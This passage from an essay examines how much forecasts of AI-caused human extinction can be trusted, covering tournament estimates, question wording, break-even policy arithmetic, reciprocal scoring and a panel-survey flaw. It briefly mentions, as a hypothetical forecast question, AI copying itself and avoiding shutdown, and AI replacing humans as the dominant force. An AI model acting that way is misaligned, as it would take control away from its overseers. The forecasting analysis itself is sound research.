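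The spread of the estimates supports them. A quarter of the tournament's AI experts gave at least 12% and another quarter gave 0.25% or less. The wording of a question can matter even more. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (Bouchard, 2025) describes a separate survey in which the institute asked members of the public for the probability of human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5% when they had to give a percentage, but 1 in 15 million when they had to give odds and saw examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning. It would be worth testing an institute employee's guess that this effect was weaker among the tournament's participants. The employee reasoned that most experts already had considered views and that superforecasters are used to small probabilities.

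Narayanan and Kapoor also believe the estimates are probably too high, partly because people who expect AI to change the world are more likely to become AI researchers. They add that a forecaster who is unsure of a tiny probability has a reason to state the higher end of her range, since the log score penalizes a forecast that is too low much more than one that is too high. But this incentive doesn't distort her forecast. If she thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million, her probability of extinction is the average of the two, about 0.5%. She should use that number in a decision, even though it is close to the top of her range.

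Narayanan and Kapoor discuss only reasons why estimates of extinction risk might be too high, because they think the burden of proof lies with people who want to restrict AI. A reader of their essay objected that, given the uncertainty, the estimates could also be too low. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, but this is also a judgement about probabilities, with no more data behind it than the estimates they reject.

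More generally, a government can't avoid the question by refusing to name a number. Suppose a safety rule would cost $100 billion and remove a tenth of the risk. Count the loss from extinction as $1 million for each of 8 billion people, and ignore future generations. The rule is worth its cost if the probability of extinction is above

$100 billion / (0.1 × $8,000 trillion) = 0.0125%

A government that rejects the rule because of its cost is acting as if the probability were lower than that, but nobody can criticise its estimate unless it is stated. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, note that such judgements are already used in policy debates with minimal quality control.

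I find this reply convincing as far as it goes, but it doesn't make the estimates more reliable. The government's decision also depends on how much the rule would reduce the risk, which is at least as uncertain as the risk itself. If someone thinks the rule would remove a thousandth of the risk instead of a tenth, the break-even probability rises to 1.25%, and she could reject the rule for that reason.

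A break-even probability at least shows which decisions depend on the dispute. The $100 billion rule would be worth its cost at both 0.38% and 3%. A rule that cost $5 trillion and removed the same tenth of the risk would need a probability above 0.6%, so the two groups would disagree about it. This approach is partly consistent with the view of Narayanan and Kapoor, who want policies that make sense across a range of estimates. In the tournament, the groups agreed on priorities much more than on probabilities. When the institute asked how they would spend an additional $10,000 on preventing such disasters, both gave the largest share to AI.

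### Forecasting other people's forecasts

Nobody can score extinction forecasts against the outcome, so researchers have looked for other benchmarks. The tournament's reciprocal scoring, for example, used other people's forecasts. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose randomly assigning skilled forecasters to separate teams and asking each team to predict the other's median forecast. The teams would learn within days how accurate their predictions were.

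The method assumes that each team expects the other to work hard and answer honestly. If so, each team can best predict the other's answer by studying the question and making its own best estimate. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock admit that forecasters might instead collude, or guess without doing the work, and that organisers need rules to prevent this. They would trust the method only where it also helps to predict things that can be checked.

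Reciprocal scoring is hard to apply to extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that more work brings forecasters closer to the truth when there is so little evidence. The tournament's medians are also public now, so a participant in the next one can score well by repeating them with small changes. In 2022, a superforecaster would have received an excellent reciprocal score by repeating her colleagues' estimate of a 2.3% chance that an AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad.

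In the tournament, people who were better at predicting other participants' views gave lower estimates of extinction. The median estimate was 0.088% among the best fifth of the superforecasters and 0.24% among the best fifth of the experts, but the second figure comes from only five people. Superforecasters scored higher than experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, many of whom they may have known for years. They were no better than experts at predicting the experts' views. I would therefore lower the experts' 3% estimate only slightly.

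### Questions that divide the two sides

A second approach is to look for events in the next few years on which the two sides disagree, or which would change their minds. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tried this in 2023 with eleven people who were very worried about AI and eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. They asked about existential catastrophe, which includes both extinction and a collapse of civilisation lasting at least a million years, so the numbers aren't directly comparable with the tournament's. After eight weeks of reading and discussion, the worried group's median had moved from 25% to 20% and the sceptics' from 0.10% to 0.12%. Some of this small change had nothing to do with the discussion, since three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had begun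 to pay attention to AI after the release of GPT-4.

Rosenberg and colleagues looked for questions whose answers would bring worried and sceptical participants closer together. The best one they found was whether METR or a similar group would report by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. They expected the answer to reduce the gap between a typical worried participant and a typical sceptic from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. If every such question closed 5% of the remaining gap, halving the gap would take about fourteen independent questions, but most would be less informative than this one.

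The expected change is so small because a consistent forecaster can't expect new evidence to move her estimate in a particular direction. If she did, she should already have moved it. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with a sceptic who puts the risk at 1% and gives some event a 20% chance. If the event happens, she will raise her estimate to 3.4%, and if it doesn't, she will lower it to 0.4%. The average of these two estimates, weighted by their probabilities, is still 1%.

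Both sides also gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100, and near-term economic effects mattered little to their disagreement. But the median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force in the world by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this by 2450. The sceptics based their prior on the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried participants based theirs on the many species that died out after more intelligent humans arrived. Few events before 2030 would be much more probable under one prior than under the other.

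Most of the questions will resolve by 2030, and we will then know which side predicted the near future better. As in the tournament, the accuracy of those forecasts may be only weak evidence of who is right about 2100.

### Asking what a panel will say

Some questions are too vague to resolve directly, so researchers ask what a group of experts will later say about them. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, and asked its members what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that each description best matched what had happened. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported this predicted share of the panel as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

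Bouchard objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability, just as a forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote doesn't mean she has a 55% chance of winning. titotal, who had earlier criticised the *AI 2027* model, worked out what difference it makes. Adapting one of his examples, suppose an expert thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. If the institute scores answers by their squared error, her best answer is the average share:

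0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 36%

If the scoring uses the size of the error instead, her best answer is 20%. Conversely, under squared-error scoring, an expert who has the same expectations about the panel and answers 23% would believe that rapid progress has only about a 4% chance.

Few people would do this arithmetic in the middle of a long survey, and one superforecaster on the panel admitted that he had given his own probability of rapid progress instead. Since nobody knows how many others did the same, the 23% has no clear meaning. The institute corrected the wording in its report in December 2025. It defended asking about the panel, saying that it can score the answers in 2030 and that its main findings didn't depend on this question. titotal agreed that scoring is useful, but suggested asking people first for their own probability and then, separately, how the panel will vote.

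An organiser could ask forecasters the same two questions about extinction: what probability they give it today, and what median probability they expect a panel to give in 2035. A forecaster who trusts the panel's judgement should expect its future estimate to equal her own, on average. If she puts the risk at 0.38% but expects the panel to say 2%, she should either explain why the panel will be wrong or raise her estimate now.
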